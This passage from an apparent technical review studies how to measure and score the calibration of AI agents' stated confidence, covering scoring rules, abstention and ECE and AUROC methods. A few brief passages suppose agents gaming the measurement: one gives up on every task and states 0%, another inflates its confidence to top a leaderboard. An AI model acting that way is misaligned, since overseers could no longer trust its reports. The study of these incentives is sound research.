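where the researcher fits $a$ and $b$ to recorded outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced ECE to 0.01. That figure is probably flattering. The success rate in a sample of 100 tasks varies by about five points through luck, so even a perfectly calibrated assessor would usually score worse than 0.01, which suggests that Kaddour and colleagues fitted the correction on the same tasks they used to score it. Platt scaling also keeps the order of the patches as long as $b$ is positive, so AUROC remains 0.58, and most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to 35%.

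Kaddour and colleagues describe the bug search as the best-calibrated method, but in their results two of the models were better calibrated partway through the run. With three-quarters of the work done, ECE was 0.19 for GPT and 0.21 for Claude, compared with 0.30 and 0.24 after the bug search. The AUROCs at that earlier point were 0.53 and 0.52, which is close to chance. When most patches fail, an agent can be well calibrated just by giving low estimates.

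The bug search still makes sense for someone who wants the list of bugs, or who has no record of outcomes and so can't fit a correction. A researcher with a few hundred past results should try the correction first and then check whether the search raises AUROC.

### Own work and other agents' work

If agents favour their own work, having another model rate it should help. Kaddour and colleagues tried this on 25 tasks, with GPT and Gemini each rating both sets of patches:

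| Assessor | Average estimate, GPT's patches | Average estimate, Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

Both assessors rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. This is a simpler reading of the table than the paper's conclusion that GPT prefers its own patches, by 23 points, and that Gemini has the opposite bias. GPT's patches were in fact better over the full 100 tasks, where 35% passed compared with 22% of Gemini's. Averaged over the two assessors, the ratings were 73% for a model's own patches and 71% for the other model's, so there is little sign of favouritism, though 25 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The other model was no better at spotting failures than the model that wrote the patch, with AUROCs of 0.39 for GPT on Gemini's patches and 0.55 for Gemini on GPT's.

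Agreement between models is also poor evidence that a prediction is correct. Before the work started, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate over 50% as a predicted success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models searched for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

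A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran this test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using multiple-choice questions and six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message along with the question, and the model then stated its confidence in that answer. The researchers repeated this for all four options, so many of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen.

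Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher for answers that appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested. The effect was in the same direction but smaller on mathematics problems and on questions about popular misconceptions, averaging 10 and 8 points across the six open models.

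Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. Doing so reduced ECE by 0.18 on average in their main test, but this may reflect a general drop in confidence. Exactly one in four of the answers shown was correct, so lowering every estimate would improve calibration, and they didn't report AUROC. Their plots show no clear difference in the effect between correct and wrong answers. The wording also changed along with the speaker, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the effect.

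A model seems to make a fresh judgement when it rates an answer, which may be why the way the answer is presented affects the rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looked for traces of the stated number in a model's internal activity. A linear readout of that activity explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence just before the answer and about 75% just after it. Interfering with the activity just before the answer didn't change the number. The paper takes this as evidence that the model judges how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer.

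Presenting a patch as someone else's work is unlikely to be enough to correct overconfidence in coding agents. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the assessors already saw each patch as someone else's proposal, but the confidence they gave in ordinary reviews was still 34 to 55 points too high.

### Whether asking changes the work

When an agent has to state its confidence during a run, the request becomes part of its prompt and the number usually becomes part of its history. Either could affect what it does next. An agent that has just written 40% might run more tests, or it might give up. The researcher would then be measuring the calibration of an agent that behaves differently from the one people use.

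Although the prompt in Barkan and colleagues' study asked the agents to try their best, it also told them that the evaluation concerned the accuracy of their estimates and not their success. An agent that took this literally could abandon every task, state 0% and be right each time. The request for estimates may therefore have changed the success rates, but the study included no runs without it for comparison.

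*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a proper control, a test on single questions. The researchers removed the request for confidence from their prompts to open models to see whether asking changes the probabilities a model computes for its answers. Such a test can't settle the question for agents, because a model that answers one question has no later steps for the number to influence.

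Directly telling a model to use its stated confidence can have little effect on its decisions. In an experiment in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could decline to answer to avoid a penalty for mistakes. When an added sentence told them to base that choice on their stated confidence, they declined about as often as before. Both versions of the prompt asked for the confidence, so the comparison does not show whether asking for it has an effect.

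The most relevant evidence for agents comes from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), which compared three amounts of confidence reporting, using five models on five sets of shopping, household and website tasks. The success rate was 28.6% when the agent stated and explained its confidence at every step, 27.8% when those reports also stayed in its history, and 27.0% when it also had to rate how ambiguous the user's request was. Matsnev calls this decline "capability dilution" and attributes it to a limited reasoning budget. In runs that failed only with the ambiguity rating, he found that the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was ambiguous and little on what to do.

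The averages don't support such a general effect. Most of the decline comes from one of the 25 combinations of model and task set. On household tasks with deliberately vague instructions, DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate was 54.0% with the lightest reporting, 56.0% with the middle version and 22.9% with the heaviest. Based on the published figures, the total decline across the other 24 combinations is about 0.4 points, and their success rate rises slightly from the middle version to the heaviest. The heaviest version also told the agent to ask for clarification whenever it rated the ambiguity at 0.5 or more, which changes its behaviour directly. Every version asked for confidence, so the experiment can't show how the basic request affects success.

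As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run agents on the same tasks with and without a request for a number and compared their success rates. The experiment is simple but not small. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 1,600 runs in each group, or somewhat fewer if both groups attempt the same tasks. It should also compare the number of steps, the tests run and the cost, because an agent could reach the same success rate by a different route. (Studies that train agents to state confidence need a further control, an agent trained only to write the number in the right format.)

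Until somebody does this, the safest way to get a number during a run is to ask a copy of the agent. The researcher saves the history at a given step, sends it with the request to a separate instance of the model, and records the reply. Li and colleagues used separate calls in this way. The original agent never sees the request or the reply, so neither can affect its later actions. The method doesn't suit a study of agents that will have to state their confidence in normal use, because there the effect of the request is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

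## Scoring rules and the incentives they create

A scoring rule turns an agent's stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. If a developer selects or trains agents for good scores, or an agent tries to get one, the rule also determines which probability it is best to state, and under some rules this differs from the probability the agent believes.

### Honest and exaggerated reports

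Suppose the coding agent believes that its patch has probability $p$ of passing the hidden tests, and it writes $r$. Its squared error will be $(1-r)^2$ if the patch passes and $r^2$ if it fails, which leads to the formula used earlier for the cost of rounding:

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The agent can't change the last term. The first term is zero when $r=p$ and positive otherwise, so the agent gets its lowest expected Brier score by reporting the probability it believes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), following Gneiting and Raftery (2007), calls a scoring rule strictly proper if, for every possible belief, only reporting that belief gives the best expected score.

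Absolute error, $\lvert r-y\rvert$, looks like an equally sensible measure, but it rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)r=p+(1-2p)r$$

which is a straight line in $r$. If $p$ is above one half, the line slopes down all the way to $r=1$. For an agent that believes 0.7, the expected costs are:

| Stated probability | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
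| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent that minimised absolute error would write 100% for every patch it thought more likely than not to pass and 0% for the others, so its log would hold no more information than yes-or-no answers.

In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model plays 50 rounds of a game in which it gains or loses points according to its stated confidence $c$. One version of the game adds $c-1/k$ points for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one, where $1/k$ is the confidence of a blind guess. This rule is not strictly proper, although the paper says it is. If the model believes it is right with probability $p$, its expected gain is $(2p-1)(c-1/k)$. This is linear in $c$, so a model that believes 0.7 should state 1 to maximize its expected points.

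### Confident mistakes

Two other proper rules are common. The logarithmic rule charges $-\ln r$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it doesn't. The spherical rule awards

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}$$

in the same two cases, and higher is better. Dividing by the square root turns the pair $(r,1-r)$ into an arrow of length one. The expected score is largest when that arrow points the same way as $(p,1-p)$, which again means writing $r=p$.

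The rules differ most when an agent is confident and wrong. The table shows what each one charges for an event that doesn't happen, with the spherical score subtracted from 1 so that lower is better throughout:

| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 | 1.00 |
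| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) prefers the logarithmic rule when the main goal is to avoid false confidence. That makes sense for rare disasters. Suppose an agent's database command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data, and the agent puts the chance at 1 in 100. This error raises its expected Brier score by 8% and its expected logarithmic loss by 85%.

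The infinite penalty is a practical problem for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave Dai and Wang a confidence of 100 in 68% of its replies and was wrong in 21% of those. A researcher could replace 1 with a slightly smaller number before scoring, but the choice matters a lot. Those mistakes would add 0.66 to the model's average loss if 1 became 0.99, and 1.32 if it became 0.9999. For most calibration studies the Brier score is easier to live with. (Bounded scores also help in training: the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a combined reward makes models both accurate and calibrated covers bounded proper rules, which excludes the logarithmic one.)

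### What a low Brier score can hide

The algebra behind properness also gives Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Sort the decisions into groups by stated probability, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ decisions with probability $p_k$ and success rate $\bar y_k$. The average squared error within the group is $(p_k-\bar y_k)^2+\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$. Averaging over all $N$ decisions, with overall success rate $\bar y$, gives

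$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Resolution is the credit for sorting easy cases from hard ones.

For example, suppose an agent gives 50 patches a 90% chance of passing, and 40 pass. It gives another 50 a 40% chance, and 10 pass. Half of all the patches pass, so outcome uncertainty is 0.25. The agent's forecasts are off by 10 points for the first group and 20 for the second, which gives a calibration error of 0.025. Each group's pass rate is 30 points from the average, so resolution is 0.09. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.025 − 0.09 = 0.185.

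A stronger agent might write patches that pass 95 times out of 100 and state 75% confidence in all of them. Its calibration error is larger than the first agent's, at 0.04, and its resolution is worse, at zero. But its Brier score is 0.0875, less than half the first agent's, because its patches pass so often that its outcome uncertainty is only 0.0475.

This matters for any benchmark that scores models on their own answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter concern physical scenarios, a quarter precise arithmetic, a quarter the exact words of well-known texts, and a quarter facts the models could not look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

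Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five models did worse.

That baseline is less damning than it sounds. The random guesser's score is fairly low because its answers are usually wrong and it knows this. The five models were right on 55% to 69% of questions, where outcomes are harder to predict. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would have got by always stating its own accuracy, which the published accuracies are enough to calculate:

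| Model | Accuracy | Brier | Brier if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
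| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The models in the bottom five rows scored worse than the random guesser. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still beat their own constants, and only Flash-Lite did much worse than its own. Opus 4.6 and Gemini tied at the top, but Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so more of Gemini's score comes from getting answers right.

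A lower Brier score doesn't always mean better calibration. Opus 4.5 has a lower Brier score than Sonnet 4.5 but a higher ECE. About half of its Brier lead comes from higher accuracy, and the other half must come from better resolution, since its calibration is worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe lower Brier scores as better calibration, which is incorrect for these two models.

### Sealed forecasts of the same events

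Outcome uncertainty cancels out of the comparison if all the agents forecast the same events. In *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), five agents forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket between January and April 2026, in 50 rounds of about seven questions each. The agents could search the web and look up market prices.

Each agent sealed its forecast before the deadline by submitting a hash, a code computed from its probabilities and a random secret. After the deadline, it revealed the probabilities and the secret, and a program on a public blockchain checked that they produced the same hash. This prevented agents from copying each other's forecasts or quietly revising their own. A calibration study can use the same method to prove that its probabilities came before the outcomes, but it should also count any forecasts that agents seal and never reveal.

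Outcome uncertainty was 0.25 for every forecaster:

| Forecaster | Brier | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Market price | 0.1995 | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
| Random numbers | 0.3384 | 0.0959 | 0.0091 |

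Gemini was the best calibrated but came third, because Claude and GPT were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. GLM had the second-lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score of the five agents. None of the agents beat the market by a statistically significant margin. Claude's lead was 0.005, with a standard error of 0.004.

The parts don't add up exactly to the score, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov sorted the forecasts into ten ranges and the formula assumes that all forecasts in a range are identical. GPT's parts add up to 0.1988, which is 0.0034 above its actual score and would put it behind Gemini. This discrepancy is more than twice the gap between first and third place, which means that small differences in such a table mean little.

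A leaderboard also gives agents that want to come first an incentive to misreport their confidence, even though the Brier score is proper for an agent that wants a low expected score. Suppose two agents both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and only the lower Brier score wins a prize. If both write 0.7, they tie. If one writes 0.8 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

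### Rules that reward abstaining

An agent can also reveal something about its confidence by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks don't reward this. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". An agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

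They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected value if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

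This rule is closely related to the Brier score. If we multiply all the payoffs by $1-t$, answering becomes like paying $t$ for a ticket that is worth 1 if the answer is right. An agent with confidence $r$ should buy the ticket at any price below $r$. Averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, it earns

$$\int_0^r (y-t)\,dt=ry-\frac{r^2}{2}=\frac{y-(r-y)^2}{2}$$

This equals $y/2$ minus half the Brier score, and $y/2$ depends only on the outcome. One stated probability can therefore replace a separate answer-or-abstain decision at every threshold. A single abstention at 75% shows only that the agent's confidence was below 75%, assuming it followed the rule.

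Zong and colleagues encouraged abstaining with a prompt that listed scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under these scores, answering has the higher expected score only when confidence is above 70%. The prompt also included an instruction to state a confidence level and five principles, such as telling the truth. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of factual questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Judging by its best guesses on the remaining questions, it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones.

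So the prompt helped the model choose which questions to answer. But under the announced payoffs, the answers it gave earned an average of 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. Across all the questions, the model averaged about 0.34 points with this prompt, compared with −0.05 with the plain prompt and 0.40 for never answering.

### Bets

A bet makes the agent risk something on its judgement. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted which answers would be right. In the control runs they only made predictions. In the betting runs they started with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency called LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing the amount staked. Their instructions were to maximise their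 final balance, and they learned the results after every 25 questions.

Larger bets were right more often:

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

The stakes clearly carried some information, but time may explain part of the pattern. Each round had 150 predictions, so the starting balance allowed an average stake of about 6,700. By the last round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, enough for an average stake of nearly 29,000. Accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Late bets were therefore both larger and more accurate, but this can't explain a group that was right 99% of the time.

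A stake is also hard to convert into a probability. At even odds, a stake $s$ has an expected gain of $s(2p-1)$, which is again linear in $s$. An agent that cares only about its expected balance should therefore put as much as it can on its surest predictions, whether it thinks they have a 75% or a 95% chance. A more cautious bettor might follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of its money. For a single even-odds bet, this means staking a share $2p-1$ of the balance. That share would reveal the probability, but Todasco limited stakes to a tenth of the starting balance, which a Kelly bettor would already reach at 55% confidence.

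The ticket from the previous section avoids this problem. The agent states $r$, the researcher draws a price at random, and the agent buys the ticket if the price is below $r$. Its best policy is to state the probability it believes. But this is the Brier score presented as a purchase, and it still requires the agent to write a probability. Todasco's control runs had no stated probabilities, so they can't show whether stakes carry more information than a request for a number.

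### Whether a score named in the prompt changes anything

These derivations all assume an agent that tries to get a good score. An experimenter who pays people can reasonably assume that they want more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that a similar assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that a credible incentive is hard to offer in a simulation. Points in a prompt are only text, and the model may respond to the wording rather than try to earn them.

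Todasco's overall results give weak support for motivation. Accuracy was 81.5% in the betting runs and 79.1% in the control runs, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089). In the first round, before any feedback, the bettors were four percentage points less accurate than the control group. They improved faster afterwards, possibly because they saw their balance change.

Zong and colleagues made the payoffs extreme to see how GPT-5 mini would react, using a prompt without the principles:

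| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Errors held back | Correct answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 32% |

A hundredfold penalty for mistakes made no real difference, although it should have stopped the model from answering unless it was almost certain. A large reward for abstaining did have an effect, but the model still gave about two-thirds of its correct answers when abstaining would have scored 40 times as much.

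*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models with prompts that set the penalty for a wrong answer anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points, with 0 for abstaining. The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was high. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the threshold from the wording around it. The prompt gave the threshold and the scoring, and in half of the conditions it also had the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates of 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

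| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line had a very large effect, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. Without the line, the higher threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. Taken alone, the 91% at a threshold of 75% could suggest that the models were following the rule. In a further test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04.

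Stronger models may do better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, although its actual abstention rate rose only from 63% to 66% as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. According to Moon, the four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) abstained more at higher thresholds. However, at 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

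Even an improper rule may do little harm if models don't respond to its incentives. The linear rule in *REHEARSE* should have pushed models towards extreme confidence. But when they answered new questions after playing the game, their ECE was on average 0.011 worse than with the logarithmic rule, a difference within the variation between runs. Perhaps practice with feedback helped the models, regardless of how the game awarded points.

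People don't always respond to a proper rule as the theory predicts either. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied the binarized scoring rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Under this rule, a better score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, so in theory people should report truthfully whatever their attitude to risk. But participants reported less truthfully when they had information about the incentives, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale. This is a different problem from a model ignoring points, because the participants had real money at stake, but researchers should be wary of explaining the scoring rule to either people or models.

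It is safer to ask for the probability in plain words and use the scoring rule only in the analysis. A researcher who wants to name the rule in the prompt can first test the prompt with and without it on events with known probabilities, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of seven red and three blue balls. If the agent answers 70% without the rule and 90% with it, naming the rule has made the measurement worse.

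## Estimating calibration from many decisions in the same run

Suppose the coding agent has submitted patches for 200 different bugs, each with a stated probability that the hidden tests will pass. It used only five numbers:

| Stated confidence | Patches | Passed | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
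| 0.80 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. If the agent is calibrated, the points differ from the diagonal only by chance. Here the points for 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 lie below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the other two lie above. The diagram should also show the number of patches behind each point. With 20 patches, the success rate of 0.40 is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way.

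ECE is the average of the absolute values in the last column, weighted by the number of patches, which comes to 0.108. The researcher can compute an interval for it with a bootstrap, drawing 200 patches at random from the record with replacement and computing ECE for that sample. She repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which for this table runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.16.

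A perfectly calibrated agent wouldn't get an ECE of 0 on a record like this, because luck moves every success rate a little and ECE counts each movement as an error. Its expected score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

where $p_b$ is the confidence in group $b$, $n_b$ is the number of patches in it and $N$ is the total. For these five groups the formula gives 0.045. The researcher can also simulate this by keeping the 200 stated numbers and drawing each outcome at random with the stated probability. Such an agent would rarely score above 0.08, so the observed 0.108 is good evidence of miscalibration. With 20 patches instead of 200, the expected score from luck alone would be about 0.14.

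The overconfidence measure doesn't have this bias, because lucky and unlucky groups cancel out. In the example, the agent is overconfident by 7 points, with an interval from about 1 to 13.

### How the grouping changes the result

The same 200 patches give quite different ECEs if the researcher groups them differently:

| Grouping | ECE |
|---|---|
| One group for each stated number | 0.108 |
| Ten equal ranges, with 0.80 at the bottom of a range | 0.093 |
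| Ten equal ranges, with 0.80 at the top of a range | 0.088 |
| Five equal ranges | 0.073 |

Wider ranges let overconfidence at one number cancel underconfidence at another. The two middle rows differ only in where the program puts numbers that fall exactly on an edge. This matters because agents mostly give round numbers, and many of those are edges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the printed formula puts 0.80 at the top of one range, but the description and plots put it at the bottom of the next. They group replies of exactly 1.0 separately, so claims of certainty are not mixed with replies in the 0.90s.

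Adaptive versions of ECE, which put the same number of decisions in each group, avoid nearly empty groups but don't work well when many forecasts are the same round number. With five groups of 40, the 60 patches at 0.80 don't fit in one group, so the program has to split identical forecasts, and the result may depend on row order.

A smoothed version has no edges. It estimates the success rate at each confidence level $p$ from all the decisions, giving more weight to nearby ones:

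$$\hat y(p)=\frac{\sum_i K(p-p_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(p-p_i)}$$

The weight $K$ is largest when $p_i=p$ and shrinks as $p_i$ moves away from $p$. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.10. Then the patches at 0.75 get half weight in the estimate for 0.80, and the estimated success rate at 0.80 becomes 55/80, or 0.69, instead of 0.65. A small change in a stated number no longer moves a patch into another group, but the researcher has to choose the width of the smoothing.

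Debiased versions subtract an estimate of the error due to chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that none of these methods resolves the problem, and they advise reporting how the result changes under several reasonable groupings. For an agent that uses only a few numbers, one group per number is the least arbitrary choice, provided the report also gives the score a calibrated agent would get by chance.

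### Five thousand steps with a hundred outcomes

So far each patch had its own outcome. If the agent instead makes 100 runs of 50 steps and states at every step the probability that the run will succeed, the record has 5,000 rows. But the hidden tests pass or fail only once per run, so those rows hold 100 outcomes, each copied 50 times.

If the agent always states 65% and 60 of the runs succeed, it looks overconfident by 5 points. An analyst who treats the rows as independent gets a margin of error of 1.4 points and announces a clear result. The correct margin is 9.6 points, and the record is perfectly compatible with good calibration. In general, if each group has $m$ rows whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the success rate is larger than for independent rows by a factor of

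$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

All the outcomes within a run are identical, so $\rho=1$ and the factor is 50. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that factor, about seven. The extra steps show how confidence changes during a run, but they add no evidence about how often the runs succeed.

The remedy is to bootstrap whole runs, drawing 100 at random with replacement and keeping every step of each one. Lin and colleagues compared this with drawing individual steps, using runs that averaged 3.2 steps. The margin on ECE was 0.032 when they drew runs and 0.027 when they drew steps. The difference was small because the runs were short.

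If the agent attempts each task several times, the attempts share the task's difficulty, so the bootstrap should resample whole tasks. Lin and colleagues did this for 512 runs on 134 household games in ALFWorld. Hathidara also resampled whole tasks for agents acting live. For recorded runs he resampled single steps, and he acknowledges that the resulting confidence intervals understate the uncertainty.

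An analyst who fits a correction to the stated numbers has to refit it in every bootstrap sample. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. In one case, Lin and colleagues got an ECE interval of 0.018 to 0.076 without refitting and 0.017 to 0.133 with refitting.

Long runs also contribute more rows, and they fail more often. In Hathidara's test of an untrained agent in ALFWorld, 20% of the runs succeeded, but successful runs contained only 6% of the steps. An agent that correctly stated 20% at the start of every run and never changed its estimate would look 14 points overconfident in the table of steps. Some of that overconfidence is real, since the agent should have lowered its estimate as a run got longer. But the researcher needs to know whether a figure describes the average step or the average run, and Lin and colleagues recommend reporting both.

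For a sample-size calculation, suppose the researcher wants to measure overconfidence to within 5 points and expects about 60% of runs to succeed. If she attempts each task once, she needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{0.05^2}\approx 369$$

runs. This allows for an agent that gives the same number every time, and she can manage with fewer if its confidence predicts outcomes well. If she makes four attempts at each task instead, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is $1+3\times0.5=2.5$. She then needs about 920 runs on 230 tasks. The number of steps per run doesn't enter the calculation at all. Finding out whether the agent's 80% estimates are right to within 5 points takes about 250 runs at 80% alone, so a full reliability diagram needs far more data than a single average.

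### Four AUROC comparisons

Repeated outcomes can also make AUROC itself misleading, as well as its interval. Suppose the agent attempts the same bug twice, succeeding after 5 steps in one attempt and failing after 30 in the other. In both, it states 90% at the first step and lowers its estimate by one point at each later step. If the researcher compares every step of the successful attempt with every step of the failed one, AUROC is 0.92, because most of the failed attempt's steps come late. But the agent had the same confidence at every step both attempts reached, so its estimates could not help anyone decide which attempt to stop.

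Hathidara identifies three reasons why confidence may be higher on the steps of successful runs: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the step comes at a favourable point in the run. He computes AUROC in four ways to separate these reasons. The table gives his results for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks. The last column ignores confidence and ranks earlier steps above later ones.

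| Comparison | Steps compared | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Between tasks | The same steps, but each gets the average confidence for its task | 0.88 | not given |
| Within a task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Within a task, at the same step | The same attempts, at the same step number | 0.63 | 0.50 |

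The step number predicts success so well because successful runs stop early, while failing ones continue to the step limit. In the first three steps, however, its AUROC is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence.

This agent was much better at recognising hard tasks than at recognising attempts that were going wrong. An engineer deciding which tasks to give the agent needs the comparison between tasks. To decide whether to stop a run at step 14, she needs the comparison within a task at the same step. That comparison is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires tasks with at least one success and one failure. Only 20 of the 128 tasks qualified, and the 95% interval for the 0.63 estimate is 0.57 to 0.72.

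A high pooled AUROC can therefore be weak evidence of foresight, even for an agent with special training. Hathidara trained the same model to predict the outcome of its runs and tested it on recorded runs in three environments: ALFWorld, the text-adventure games of TextWorld and the online shop WebShop. He then predicted success from just the step number and the length of the agent's output:

| Pooled AUROC | Trained confidence | Step number and output length |
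|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.850 | 0.799 |

This baseline beat the confidence numbers in two of the three environments without using them. WebShop was the exception, but only about 20 steps in its test data came from successful runs, so at most about 20 runs succeeded.
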